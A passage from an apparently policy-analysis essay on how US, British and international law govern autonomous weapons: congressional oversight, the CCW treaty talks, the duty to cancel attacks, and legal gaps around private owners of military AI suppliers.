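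Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 and, until the end of 2029, to report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither requirement gives Congress a vote on a particular weapon.

The main pending proposal, described in National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, is section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027. It would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. This could speed up training and purchasing, but the people who want a weapon in service would also help judge whether it is ready.

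A single command for autonomous forces is also in tension with the rule that Davidson and colleagues want, under which no one person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The tension would be more serious if the command controlled the drones itself than if it trained and equipped units for other commanders. Congress may not get to decide whether the command is created, because the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon was still planning the command in December 2026, although support in Congress looked doubtful.

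### The British debate

Since 2022, Britain's published policy has been to oppose weapons that operate without human involvement suited to the context. Ministers could change this policy without a new law. Officials are considering whether to stop requiring humans to choose every target. One argued to the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as Semafor reported in June 2026. Other NATO countries are having similar debates.

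An army might want faster weapons for this reason, but that doesn't justify giving up the ability to stop them. Britain could let a weapon choose its own targets and still require a supervisor who can stop it. Enemy jamming of radio links makes that compromise difficult. An army that stops requiring a human to choose targets because of jamming will be under pressure to drop the supervisor requirement for the same reason.

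### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those in charge of an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol. The United States never ratified it, though it accepts some of its rules as binding on everyone.

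The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to apply to a drone with no data link, because its commander may never learn that it is diving at a bus and could not call it off anyway. The protocol does not state that every weapon must have a stop command. A lawyer could still argue that launching such a drone near civilians breaks the separate duty to take feasible precautions. That seems right for a city, but it is much less clear for an empty stretch of front line.

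### The treaty talks in Geneva

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement behind the mine standards described earlier. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them.

In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to Adevărul's summary, the United States and Russia pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, with the UN's cameras off and civil society groups out of the room. Each country had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The negotiators cut requirements that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, that weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that states take ethical considerations into account. The account relies on people who spoke to the Washington Post about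 a closed meeting, and neither government commented.

Existing humanitarian law still applies, so the cuts do not make unchecked strikes lawful. But a rule about checking targets would have been easier to enforce than a general duty to take precautions, because investigators can establish whether anyone looked at the target.

At the convention's review conference in November, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.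 Delegates said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to negotiations.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames the United States as well. His detailed account of the final hours supports the charge against Russia more strongly than the one against the United States, though he also describes concessions meant to win over both countries.

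Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than changing the verb. Russia could have blocked the result of a negotiation just as easily, but a text that promised prohibitions would at least have settled the purpose of the talks. The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted more than 95 countries in favour during the conference, Anews reports. In October, 163 states had backed a UN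 resolution calling for negotiations. Opponents argue that existing humanitarian law is enough.

Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. They would get a stronger text, but the countries whose armies matter most probably wouldn't join. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was also negotiated outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several European countries on Russia's border have since left it.

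The proposed treaty would also leave out much of the domestic danger, because the convention it would be added to applies only to armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A president who used autonomous weapons against protesters could be challenged under human rights law and in domestic courts, but not under the treaty. A ban on weapons that target people would still help against a coup, because it would give officers and engineers a clear reason to refuse to build or use them.

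### Laws that reach a weapon's owner

None of the military rules directly controls who may own a supplier. Suppose an American citizen has voting control of a company that runs a satellite network and writes the control software for a military drone swarm. The Pentagon owns the drones, and the company has a valid contract. The citizen considers ordering staff to cut the network's coverage or alter the software.

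Export rules do little here because they control who receives a weapon. A company needs a government licence to send most weapons abroad, and American arms manufacturers must register with the State Department even if they export nothing. But a company supplying its own country's armed forces at home usually needs no export licence, and a licence wouldn't stop the company's owner from interfering with the product later.

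Laws on private possession apply to the weapons themselves. Federal firearms law requires private owners to register explosive devices and bars them from owning machine guns made since 1986, with exceptions for work done for the government. A 2018 law bans flying an armed drone without the aviation authority's permission, and Congress set the fine at up to $25,000. The owner in this example possesses no armed drones, only the means to direct or disable the Pentagon's. Similarly, the company in Davidson and colleagues' story breaks no weapons law until its robots start making drones.

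Many US states also ban private military units. In 1886 the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that forbade "bodies of men" to organise or drill as a military company without permission. That wording may not clearly cover a single owner with 10,000 machines. A court might interpret it broadly enough to do so, but legislators wrote such laws assuming that a private army needs people.

Foreign-ownership rules cover who controls a company, which makes them the closest model for the rules that are missing. The president can block a foreign takeover of an American company on security grounds after a government committee has reviewed it. A defence contractor under foreign influence may have to put its classified work under directors whom the government approves. Neither rule applies to American owners. The government can refuse a security clearance to a chief executive it distrusts, and the company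 could then lose its classified work. But the executive would keep voting control of the company, and the army might lose its supplier.

Sabotage laws could apply to an owner who deliberately damaged military equipment. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, probably long after the battle, and it is unclear whether refusing to provide coverage counts as damage.

The president can also make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others under the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers Congress has to keep renewing. The act works best when a factory is slow to deliver. It would have done little for troops who lost their connection for a few hours or days, and it is uncertain whether it can force a company to change a product. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the customer will not accept its usual terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it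 does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without its two exclusions, but Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has ruled on the question.

In a declared war or national emergency, the president can also take control of communications equipment under the Communications Act, which would presumably allow him to keep the network running against its owner's wishes. That would protect an army from the owner in this example, but it would also give control of the network to a president who planned to misuse the swarm that depends on it. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills less than two months after he ordered it, because Congress had not authorised it. A president who acted within a power Congress had already granted would be harder to stop in court, and even a ruling within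 two months could come too late to stop a coup.
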